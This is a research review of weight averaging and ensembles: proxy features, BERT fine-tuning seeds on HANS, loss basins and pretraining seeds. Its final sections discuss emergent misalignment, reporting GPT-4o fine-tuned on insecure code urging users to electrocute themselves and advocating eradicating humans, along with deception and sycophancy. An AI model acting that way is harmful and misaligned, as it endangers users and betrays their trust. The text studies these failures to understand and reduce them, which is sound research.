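
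Training one model on both samples worked about as well, with gaps of 0.099 for age and 0.033 for gender, and it was more accurate than the averaged model. Pooling weakens the correlations in the data. If the samples are the same size, the male share of positive tweets falls from 80% to 65%. Pooling did not weaken the token rules, because each still fitted its own altered reviews perfectly. A developer who can pool the data may therefore not need averaging to reduce bias from uneven sampling.

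### When every member learns color

In all these cases, the researchers gave the members different proxies. In ColoredMNIST, the set of red and green digits, every member has the same proxy, color. Ramé and colleagues used three versions, in which color matches the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time. They trained on two versions and tested on the third, combining up to 60 runs with different data orders and training settings.

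| How often color matches the label in the test data | Typical single run (%) | Ensemble of 20 (%) | Weight average of 20 (%) | Weight average of 60 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.5 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 69.3 |
| 80% | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| 10% | 10.3 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 |

The bottom row matters most. There are only two labels, so guessing would score 50%, and a network that looked only at color would score 10%. The single runs, the ensemble and the weight averages all score about 10%, and using 60 runs instead of one made no difference. The networks had evidently learned color and almost nothing else that affected their answers.

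The runs differed slightly, however. The single runs that the researchers selected using test data scored 21.5% on average. That is still much worse than guessing, but it suggests that a few runs relied on color somewhat less. The weight average of 20 runs lost this advantage. Averaging weakens whatever is uncommon among the members, which can include a better rule that only a few of them learned.

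IRM and Fishr, two training methods designed to discourage reliance on unstable features, reached 58.5% and 58.9% when test data was used to choose the model. Without test data to guide that choice, they also scored about 10%.

### When members rely on different proxies

Lin and colleagues describe how averaging can succeed even when every member is wrong. Suppose that networks must tell dogs, cows and camels apart. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One network learns to use shape and background, and another learns to use shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass, and they produce these logits:

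| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network that uses fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each network gives the wrong answer, but their average is right because both give some support to "dog" and they disagree about the alternative. If both had used background, both would have output (0.4, 0.6, 0), and their average would have been the same, so the answer would still be "cow".

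With more members, the result depends on how evenly they split. If a fraction s of them use background and the rest use fur, the average logits are 0.4 for dog, 0.6s for cow and 0.6(1 − s) for camel. The average is right only if s is between one third and two thirds. For example, if seven members in ten use background, the average model predicts "cow", with a logit of 0.42 against 0.40 for dog.

Averaging outputs can correct a unanimous mistake only if there are also at least three possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a request is harmful, members that are all wrong favor the same answer, so the average of their logits favors it too.

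#### Photographs that both models get wrong

To see whether such rescues happen in practice, Lin and colleagues examined WiSE-FT, a 2022 method that averages the weights of a pretrained model with those of its fine-tuned version. They used a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. On five shifted sets of images, the pretrained model had an average accuracy of 58.1%, the fine-tuned model 53.8%, and the weight-averaged model 63.0%.

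They then sorted the images by which of the three models were right. They call an image "FalseFalseTrue" if both original models get it wrong and the average gets it right. The opposite case, where both originals are right and the average is wrong, made up about 0.5% of every dataset. FalseFalseTrue images were much more common, especially in the shifted sets. They used the opposite case to estimate how often averaging changes an answer by accident, and subtracted that from the FalseFalseTrue count. On two of the shifted sets, the remaining FalseFalseTrue images outnumbered the entire gain in correct answers.

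That is possible because the average sometimes did worse than the better model on images that exactly one of the two models got right. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. On one shifted set, the fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 37% but an average confidence above 70%, so its mistakes dominated the average. In the dog example, if the logits of the network that uses fur were three times as large, the average would be (0.8, 0.3, 0.9), and the answer would be "camel". Fine-tuning with label smoothing and Mixup, two standard techniques that limit overconfidence, raised the accuracy of the average on the shifted sets from 63.0% to 64.9%.

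However, WiSE-FT is a favorable case for averaging. One model was trained on images and captions, and the other was also trained on ImageNet labels, so the two were likely to rely on different features. Two fine-tuning runs with different seeds are much less likely to do so.

#### How overlap enters the theorem

The theorem by Lin and colleagues covers a simplified problem with three classes. Each network uses some reliable features, which always indicate the right class, and some proxies, which always do so in training but not always in the test data. In the test data, each proxy breaks independently with probability p and then indicates a class at random. The network chooses the class that most of its features indicate.

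When p = 0.9, a network with two reliable features and three proxies has an accuracy of 1 − 0.054 − 0.081, or 86.5%. With probability 0.054, all three proxies indicate the same wrong class, and the network is wrong. With probability 0.162, two proxies indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other. This produces a tie, and the network chooses the wrong class half the time, which accounts for the 0.081.

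An ensemble of two such networks with no features in common is 97.3% accurate, because more proxies must fail in the same direction to outweigh the reliable features. If the networks share one reliable feature and one proxy, the accuracy is 94.6%. If they share all their features, it falls back to 86.5%.

More generally, the theorem expresses a network's accuracy as an increasing function of a quantity t, which depends on p and the numbers of reliable features and proxies. For two networks with equal numbers of features, an ensemble multiplies t by

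√(2 / (1 + ρ))

where ρ is the fraction of each network's proxies that the other also uses. The expression under the root is the effective number of members from the theory of correlated errors, with shared proxies in the place of correlation. When ρ is 1, the factor is 1 and the ensemble gains nothing.

A weight average gives shared features extra influence, so it depends more heavily than an ensemble on the overlap between networks. In one simulation, each network had five reliable features and 20 proxies, and the networks shared four reliable features but only one proxy. Single networks were right about 94% of the time, the ensemble 98.9%, and the weight average 99.9%. Real fine-tuned models may share reliable features more than proxies, but the paper presents this as a conjecture. The theorem also assumes that proxies break independently. If one change in the environment made them all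 indicate the same wrong class, using more of them would not help.

#### One proxy or thirty-two

Lin and colleagues tested the role of overlap with two sets of digits. In MultiColorMNIST, each image contains a digit and 32 color patches, and in training the color of every patch matches the digit perfectly. In the test data, each patch takes a random color with probability p. SingleColorMNIST is similar, except that all 32 patches have the same color, so there is only one proxy. The researchers trained small networks from different random starting weights and combined them in ensembles. These are the results for p = 0.8:

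| Networks in the ensemble | MultiColorMNIST accuracy (%) | SingleColorMNIST accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 63.5 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 27.8 |

With one proxy, combining networks did not improve accuracy. Every ensemble scored almost exactly 28%, the score expected from a network that used only color. Such a network would be right on the 20% of images whose color stayed the same and on a tenth of the others. With 32 proxies, different networks used different patches, and combining 16 networks raised accuracy by more than 15 percentage points.

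Even this success was limited. The ensemble improved by using more patches, and the result gives no evidence that it relied more on the digit's shape. Its accuracy fell to 34.5% when p rose to 0.9. The networks also had different starting weights, whereas fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint mostly share theirs, and the researchers did not test weight averages on these images.

### Unwanted behavior in merged language models

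Work on large language models often removes an unwanted behavior by subtraction. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), describes the procedure. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to show a particular bias, takes the change in its weights, τ, and subtracts a multiple of it from the original model:

θ₀ − ατ

The developer has to know which bias to look for and usually has to train a model that displays it. Averaging requires neither, but it dilutes only a bias that one member has, not one that all members share.

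The survey also covers TIES-Merging, which uses the sign of each weight's change to handle conflicts between members. The survey recommends this method for models aligned to different values because it preserves the dominant signal in each weight, so it would probably also preserve a proxy that most members had learned.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) warns in its broader impacts statement that combining models without knowing their training data can amplify undesirable behavior from individual members. This warning is not an experimental result. It does not necessarily conflict with the findings on BERT, because some merging methods add the members' changes together instead of averaging them, so a change that only one member made can keep its full size.

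### Who decides what the members share

Averaging keeps what the members share and weakens the rest, but in these experiments the researchers largely decided what the members would share. Zaman and colleagues gave each BERT model a different rule by training it on different data. ColoredMNIST had one easy proxy that every run could find, while MultiColorMNIST had 32 equally good ones, so different networks could by chance come to rely on different patches.

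These experiments do not show how often fine-tuning runs from a common checkpoint learn the same proxy. The BERT models shared a checkpoint but learned different rules, so sharing a checkpoint does not guarantee that models learn the same proxy when their data differ. Runs that differ only in their seed all see the same data. To find out whether they learn the same proxy, researchers have to repeat ordinary fine-tuning many times and test each run on inputs where the possible rules give different answers.

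## Repeated fine-tuning from one checkpoint: what the runs share and where they differ

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT checkpoint 100 times on the same examples. They then tested every run on sentences where a proxy the model was likely to have learned gives the wrong answer. The runs were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On the unfamiliar sentences, nearly all of them failed in some ways, but they differed widely in others. The results support both the worry that runs share errors and the hope that averaging can cancel some errors.

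### One hundred runs of BERT

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers trained for three epochs on MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs. Only the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the examples varied between runs.

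All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs. Two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. Out of 9,815 pairs, every run was right on 6,526 and every run was wrong on 526. A typical run made about 1,570 errors, so a third of its errors were on pairs that every run got wrong, and no vote among the runs could correct them. On the remaining 28% of pairs, some runs were right and others wrong, so a vote would correct a run's error whenever most of the others were right.

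These figures also give a rough lower bound on the correlation between two runs' errors. If each run is wrong on 16% of pairs and they disagree on 6.9%, both must be wrong on at least 12.5% (16 − 6.9/2), even if one run is right in every disagreement. Independent errors would coincide on only 2.6%. The correlation is therefore at least 0.74 on data much like the training data.

McCoy and colleagues point out that some of the 526 pairs behind these shared errors arguably have the wrong label in the dataset. Others require counting or everyday knowledge, such as the length of a forearm. In still others, the two sentences share most of their words but the right answer is not "entailment", which suggests that all the runs had learned to rely on shared words.

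### What HANS tests

McCoy, Linzen and Ellie Pavlick had built HANS, a test for this proxy. One of its pairs has the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". The hypothesis uses only words from the premise, so a model that relies on shared words answers "entailment". The right answer is "non-entailment", the label HANS uses for both contradictory and neutral pairs.

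HANS covers three proxy rules for predicting that a premise entails a hypothesis. The lexical overlap rule predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis is made of words from the premise. The subsequence rule requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent rule requires it to be a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. Each rule gives the right answer on half of its test pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. Guessing would score 50%.

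| Rule | Accuracy where the rule is right (%) | Accuracy where the rule is wrong (%) | Mean where the rule is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 93 to 98 | 5 to 55 | 28 |
| Subsequence | 98 to 100 | 1 to 14 | 5 |
| Constituent | 96 to 100 | 3 to 24 | 13 |

Accuracy was fairly consistent across runs in five of the six categories, but in two of these the runs were consistently wrong. On pairs that break the subsequence rule, the best of 100 runs scored 14%, far below guessing. Changing the seed did not produce any run that avoided relying on this rule.

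On the lexical-overlap pairs that break the rule, however, the seed had a large effect on some constructions and almost none on others. Accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctor and the lawyer, ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. On pairs with a prepositional phrase it ranged from 4% to 76%. No run scored above 4% on passive sentences, where a model might read "The senators were helped by the managers" as meaning that the senators helped the managers.

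McCoy and colleagues did not combine the runs, but their mean accuracies limit how accurate a majority vote could be. A vote is right on a pair only if more than half of the runs are right. If the mean accuracy is 19%, that can happen on at most 38% of pairs, and possibly on far fewer. The vote would therefore do worse on swapped sentences than the best single run. The better rule is uncommon among these runs, so averaging tends to remove it.

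The researchers suggest that the training loss has many local minima that are equally easy to reach, so small random differences determine which one a run ends in. As remedies, they propose models with stronger inductive biases or training data that covers more constructions. The second resembles what worked in CoinRun, where including a few levels with the coin in random places changed which rule the agent learned.

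The fine-tuning seed sets the final layer's starting values and the order of the training data, and both seem to matter. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* combined each of up to 25 sets of starting values with each of up to 25 data orders. The two contributed about equally to the variation in scores, although the final layer held only 0.0006% of the model's weights. These were ordinary validation scores, however, and part of the variation came from runs on small datasets that failed to train at all.

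### Barriers between runs

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used the same 100 models to test whether runs that behave differently share a basin. They took the five best and five worst models on the lexical-overlap pairs that break the rule. Then they moved in a straight line from one model's weights to another's and measured the loss on MNLI at every tenth of the way.

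The best models were well connected to one another, and so were the worst. Between a good model and a bad one, the loss usually rose along the way. The height of this barrier is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the two models' own losses:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ]

Here L is the loss and α runs from 0 to 1. The barrier height can miss a bump that lies between two dips. For example, if the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50, the barrier height is zero because the middle point is below the ends, even though the loss rises by 0.08 from either dip to the middle.

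Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the **convexity gap**, the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models. In the example it is 0.08. A small gap means the loss falls towards one shared low region, which is closer to what people usually mean by a basin. The researchers computed the gap for every pair of models and clustered models with small gaps between them.

| | Larger cluster, 88 runs | Smaller cluster, 12 runs |
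|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on MNLI (%) | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| Mean accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs that break the rule (%) | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| Standard deviation of that accuracy (points) | 11.0 | 3.3 |

Models in the smaller cluster behaved as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. Models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar, but they tended to follow the constituent rule, which is also a proxy. Juneja and colleagues call models with high scores on such tests "generalizing" models, though the larger cluster's mean of 30% is well below what guessing would score. The clusters therefore differ mainly in which imperfect rule their models follow, and neither cluster follows the intended rule.

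Based on the table's means and standard deviations, the difference between clusters accounts for about 29% of the variance in these scores. The other 71% lies within clusters, so two runs in the same basin can still handle unfamiliar sentences quite differently.

The clusters also differ in ordinary MNLI accuracy, so general model quality might explain part of the pattern. Juneja and colleagues think it is not the main explanation, because models that did better on pairs that break the constituent rule tended to do worse on MNLI.

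Related patterns appeared on two other tasks. In 100 runs on Quora question pairs, where the model decides whether two questions are duplicates, the runs again formed two clusters, but the clusters' scores on reworded questions differed only slightly (0.436 and 0.424). Of 48 runs on judging whether sentences are grammatical, one lay outside the main basin. Its score was ordinary on familiar kinds of sentences but the best of all the runs on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

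Longer training does not seem to bring the clusters together. During training on the Quora pairs, some runs near the boundary drifted into the larger cluster, while runs near the center of either cluster moved further in. Convexity gaps in the training loss also predicted HANS scores, so a developer could use them to look for such clusters without an out-of-distribution test, but could not tell from the gaps alone which cluster behaves better.

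### What the barriers mean for averaging

Averaging the weights of models in the same basin keeps the ordinary loss low, but its effect on unfamiliar inputs is less clear. An equal average of two of the worst models had a clearly lower loss on the lexical-overlap pairs than either model alone, which is evidence that averaging can reduce a shared weakness. But accuracy did not consistently rise when the loss fell. The averaged models were probably less confident in their wrong answers without changing many of them.

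Averaging the weights of models from different basins may produce a model on the barrier between them, where Juneja and colleagues found lower accuracy on MNLI. They suggest this could explain why model soups helped less on text classification than on images. An ensemble avoids the barrier, but if most of its members come from one basin, its answers will usually follow that basin's strategy.

If 12% of new runs landed in the smaller basin, ten runs would all land in the larger one only 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰), and nearly all the other ten-run averages would mix basins. A single run from the smaller basin would move the average only a tenth of the way towards it, so the damage might be small. A greedy soup could also leave that run out, since the barrier shows up in ordinary held-out data. However, this check protects ordinary accuracy, and it would exclude the run just as readily if it had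 learned a better rule.

### Does one checkpoint lead to one solution?

Work on merging often assumes that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in the same basin. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition for merging, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to leave the checkpoint's basin. The BERT results are a counterexample, since those runs ended in different basins even though they shared their checkpoint, data and training settings.

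Fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint may not usually settle into separate basins. Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer. RoBERTa did much better on the lexical-overlap pairs, and its runs formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as high as BERT's. The clusters also largely disappeared in BERT when they trained the final layer alone before training the rest of the network. This suggests that the randomly initialized final layer helps push runs into different basins, and that developers can reduce the effect.

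Results from image models are more favorable to the assumption. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports fine-tuning CLIP on three datasets with three seeds each, using plain stochastic gradient descent. There were no barriers between any of the runs at the points tested, even though the seed also changed the training examples. However, each run had only one labelled example per class, which is much lighter fine-tuning than the BERT runs received.

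Larger language models may have wider basins. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that random changes to the weights do less harm as models grow. Each model sits in a region where performance hardly changes, and its abilities collapse outside that region. This is encouraging for weight averaging, but fine-tuning does not move weights in random directions, and the paper also found that the loss rises steeply in the worst directions. We can also infer little from a wide basin about which rule a run has learned, as the variation within BERT's larger cluster shows.

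Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network the BERT runs diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst models on the lexical-overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. When the join came early, accuracy on MNLI hardly fell, whichever models they combined. When it came after about three quarters of the layers, accuracy fell a lot if they joined a good model to a bad one, but hardly at all if they joined two good models or two bad ones.

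The runs therefore seem to share most of their processing and to differ mainly in how the last layers use the result. This is consistent with a checkpoint holding features for more than one rule and the fine-tuning seed affecting which rule the model follows. The shared processing also means that errors from the early layers could appear in every run.

### What changes when pretraining is repeated

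All 100 BERT runs came from one checkpoint, so they cannot show how much that checkpoint mattered. McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining would produce even more variation. Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park tested this in the preprint *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using models small enough to pretrain hundreds of times.

The models learned facts about 5,175 cities from short statements, such as the distance between two cities. The text never gave coordinates, so a model had to work out an internal map. The researchers pretrained a six-layer network with 278 seeds, then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups.

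The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. The researchers treated scores up to 0.205 as no evidence of generalization, and 216 of the 278 models scored in that range. The median model still scored 0.89 on new questions of the familiar kind.

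Pretraining loss was a poor guide to which models would succeed. Among the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two scored 0.30 or more, about as many as a random choice would give. Fine-tuning 266 of the models from the point where each had reached nearly the same loss still produced scores from 0.08 to 0.45.

#### Separating the two seeds

Yang and Park ran two crossed experiments to compare the effects of the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. In one, they chose seven checkpoints ranging from poor to excellent and fine-tuned each with 14 seeds. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in scores. Choosing checkpoints this way increases that share, so the other experiment gives a fairer estimate. It used 43 randomly chosen checkpoints with ten fine-tuning seeds each, and the pretraining seed explained 73.6% of the variance.

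The variance split from the theory of averaging shows what these shares would mean for ten runs. With the variance of a single run's score set to 100, the second experiment gives:

| | One run | Mean of ten runs from one checkpoint | Mean of ten runs from ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between checkpoints | 73.6 | 73.6 | 7.4 |
| Variance within checkpoints | 26.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 100 | 76.2 | 10.0 |

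Averaging ten runs from one checkpoint removes about 24% of the variance, which lowers the standard deviation from about 0.042 to 0.037. Even averaging infinitely many runs could remove only 26.4% of the variance.

This calculation uses scores rather than individual errors, so it applies to a mean over seeds and not to an averaged model. Two runs with equal scores may fail on different questions, in which case an ensemble could correct some of their errors. The 73.6% figure is therefore not the correlation ρ between members' errors. Yang and Park did not test averaged models.

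The results for individual checkpoints show why the overall share can be misleading. One of the poor checkpoints scored between 0.05 and 0.10 with all 14 fine-tuning seeds, so a developer could not have found a good run among them. One of the intermediate checkpoints ranged from 0.09 to 0.31, so whether the model generalized at all depended on the fine-tuning seed. BERT may be like the intermediate checkpoints on swapped sentences and closer to the poor ones on passives. That would explain why McCoy's runs varied widely even though pretraining had a large effect in Yang and Park's.

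#### Why the checkpoint matters

Yang and Park traced the differences to the models' internal representations, which pretraining had produced and ordinary fine-tuning did not repair. They continued pretraining two poor models while pushing their fifth-layer activations closer to those of an excellent model, and did the same during fine-tuning. This raised the two models' scores from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to copy the excellent model's outputs instead did not help.

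Neither the starting weights nor the data order alone explained a checkpoint's quality. The researchers paired each of ten seeds' starting weights with each of the same seeds' data orders. A seed's score in its original combination did not predict how well its starting weights or data order would do in other combinations. A developer therefore cannot reuse the starting weights or data order from a good checkpoint and expect another good one.

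The exact shares probably do not carry over to other models, because these models are tiny, their world is artificial, and the test demands a specific skill that most of them never acquired. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) does offer some support from real language. It repeated BERT's pretraining with 25 seeds and found that most of the variance in a measure of gender bias came from the pretraining checkpoint.

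### Which findings hold in larger models

Since 2025, researchers have reproduced parts of this work on larger models, mostly the finding that ordinary scores vary little between runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three pretraining seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. In *Advantageous Parameter Expansion Training Makes Better Large Language Models* (2025), three fine-tuning runs of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 42.8, 43.2 and 43.1. The BERT runs were just as close on MNLI but generalized differently, so these results do not show that runs of the larger models generalize alike.

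Ordinary scores can vary between runs that differ only in seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, this variation between LoRA runs was about twice the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions.

Experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models, partly replicate the effect of the pretraining seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides models from ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes and describes them as largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Yang and Park fine-tuned models of two of these sizes on facts about invented people, cities and countries. They then asked the models which country a person lived in, when the fine-tuning data gave only the person's city and the city's country. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten seeds at 160 million parameters, and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million.

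Each checkpoint had only one fine-tuning run in that comparison, so the ranges mix the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The transfer experiment is stronger evidence that pretraining matters. With four fine-tuning seeds per condition, copying a deep-layer representation from a strong 160-million-parameter model into the weakest one raised its accuracy to 0.40, compared with 0.26 for a control that used the weak model's own representation. At 410 million parameters, the same method beat its control in 22 of 24 settings that used deep layers.

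The closest safety study of this kind is *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which fine-tuned each of several language models five times with different seeds. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, even without the harmful training examples that produce emergent misalignment. The size of the rise varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters scored between 0.73 and 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Averaging such runs might reduce the differences between them, but all five runs showed the rise.

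These studies of models with a billion or more parameters support the finding that runs can look alike on ordinary tests, and they give one example of a harmful change that every run shares. None of them combines multiple pretraining seeds with multiple fine-tuning seeds, or uses a test like HANS to distinguish between two rules that both fit the training data. They therefore don't show whether larger models also split into basins with different strategies, or how much of the variation in larger models comes from the checkpoint.

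## Misaligned generalization in language models: how much the base model decides

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it harmful in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humans (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

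In most of these studies, a second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, the rate on the eight questions was 7.5%, compared with 0.2% after fine-tuning on secure code.

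The training examples fit both a narrow rule ("write insecure code") and a broad one ("be harmful"), much as the coin at the right-hand wall fit two rules in CoinRun. If separate fine-tunes of one base model all learn the broad rule, averaging them probably won't remove it. "Base model" here means the model before the harmful fine-tuning, usually an assistant its developer has already trained to be safe.

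### Similar rates and shared errors

Two fine-tunes can have the same rate of misalignment and still go wrong on different prompts. Suppose each gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of prompts, and both do so on a fraction b. The correlation between their errors is then

(b − p²) / (p(1 − p))

If p is 30%, the correlation is 1 when the models fail on the same prompts (b = 30%), 0 when their failures coincide only by chance (b = 9%), and −0.43 when they never fail together. Each model's failure rate is 30% in all three cases, so equal rates are not evidence of correlated errors.

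Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice. Fine-tunes with nearly the same overall rate of bad behavior could differ widely in which behaviors had become more common.

Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the effect of averaging depends on how the ensemble chooses its answer. Suppose one model answers prompt 1 harmfully 60% of the time and prompt 2 never, while another does the reverse. If an ensemble averages their probabilities and then samples, it answers each prompt harmfully 30% of the time, so the overall rate does not change. If it always chooses the more probable kind of answer, it answers both prompts safely. But if both models usually answer prompt 1 harmfully, the ensemble does too under either method.

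### Predicting which prompts will go wrong

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) partly predicted, before fine-tuning, which prompts would be affected. They used six base models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They tested 12 combinations of model and dataset on 822 real user prompts that left room for a harmful answer.

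For each prompt x, they recorded the base model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token of the prompt. They compared this list of numbers, a(x), with the average ā over the training prompts:

distance(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), ā)

They then sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20. The closer a group was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the base models before fine-tuning.

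This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Grouping averages out much of the noise, and the researchers report the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest, although it appeared in many layers. The grading model's scores also correlated only moderately (0.60) with those of human graders.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how harmless a model's answers to individual questions would be after fine-tuning. They used activations from the assistant version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and from its pretrained predecessor, which had no safety training. For each question, they measured how strongly the activations pointed along 150 random directions. A regression on these measurements explained between 22% and 52% of the variance in harmlessness, and it worked about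 equally well with activations from either version.

These results suggest that errors would be correlated across seeds, because the predictors do not depend on the fine-tuning seed. Write the score of run m on question x as g(x) + eₘ(x), where g is the predictable part and eₘ is the rest. If the same g applies to every seed and the remaining parts are independent, the correlation between two runs' scores is

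variance of g / total variance

This is the share that the regression explains, so two runs would have a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. The correlation would be higher if the runs also shared something that the regression missed. This estimate assumes that the prediction works equally well for other seeds, which still needs testing.

Some of this correlation would come from the prompts rather than the base model, because some prompts leave more room for harm than others. A request to summarize a passage about mathematics hardly allows a coherent harmful answer, while an open question about a risky investment does. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had a language model rate this room for harm from the prompt alone, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misalignment. Even models with different bases would therefore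 make some of their errors on the same prompts.

A small comparison suggests that the base model matters. Schreiber and Goldstein published scores on the original eight questions for GPT-4o trained on insecure code, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.24. Both models did worst when asked for their wish. GPT-4o did almost as badly when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, but Qwen's answers to that question were mostly harmless. "I feel bored" was GPT-4o's best question and one of Qwen's worst. This is weak evidence, because the two teams graded answers differently and the comparison covers only eight questions.

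### The training data also matter

Fine-tunes of the same base model can also become misaligned in different ways if their training data differ. Earlier work had found that different misaligned models shared a "misalignment direction", the average difference between their activations on harmful and harmless answers. Li and colleagues found that the similarity of these directions depends on the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial training had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04.

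The difference affected behavior as well. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction from its activations cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

The format of the data seems to explain part of this. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. Askin and colleagues similarly found that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts that share the training data's task, such as giving advice, than to prompts that share its topic.

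When fine-tunes of the same base model used different datasets, some questions scored well across most of them, but the overall patterns of scores differed. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the base model alone determined the outcome, the scores would be nearly identical on every question. The members of a typical average share their data as well as their base, so they would lack the variety that comes from different datasets.

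### A search for better solutions

A model might learn harmful training examples without becoming broadly harmful. Zhang and colleagues looked for training runs with this result by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They compared the runs in pairs, looking for cases where the run with the lower training loss also behaved better on other questions, and recorded the largest such difference in alignment or harmlessness score.

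On the largest question sets, this advantage was only 1.5 to 4.1 points out of 100. It reached 16 to 17 points on a set of 24 questions, but the researchers attribute that to the small sample. The average alignment score on general user questions was about 34, so the runs were clearly misaligned as a group. Runs that fit the harmful data better were generally more misaligned.

This resembles the BERT runs on sentences that break the subsequence rule, where none of 100 seeds produced a good solution. The evidence here is narrower because it comes only from LoRA runs on one model and one dataset. There may also be a better solution that changing the schedule does not reach.

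### Shared components inside the models

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for a common mechanism in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They tested each model on 168 prompts outside its training domain and sampled eight answers per prompt.

| Training data | Misaligned answers (%) | On nine other prompts (%) | After replacing five selected heads (%) | After replacing random heads (%) |
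|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 26.8 | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Risky financial advice | 34.5 | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 27.3 | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

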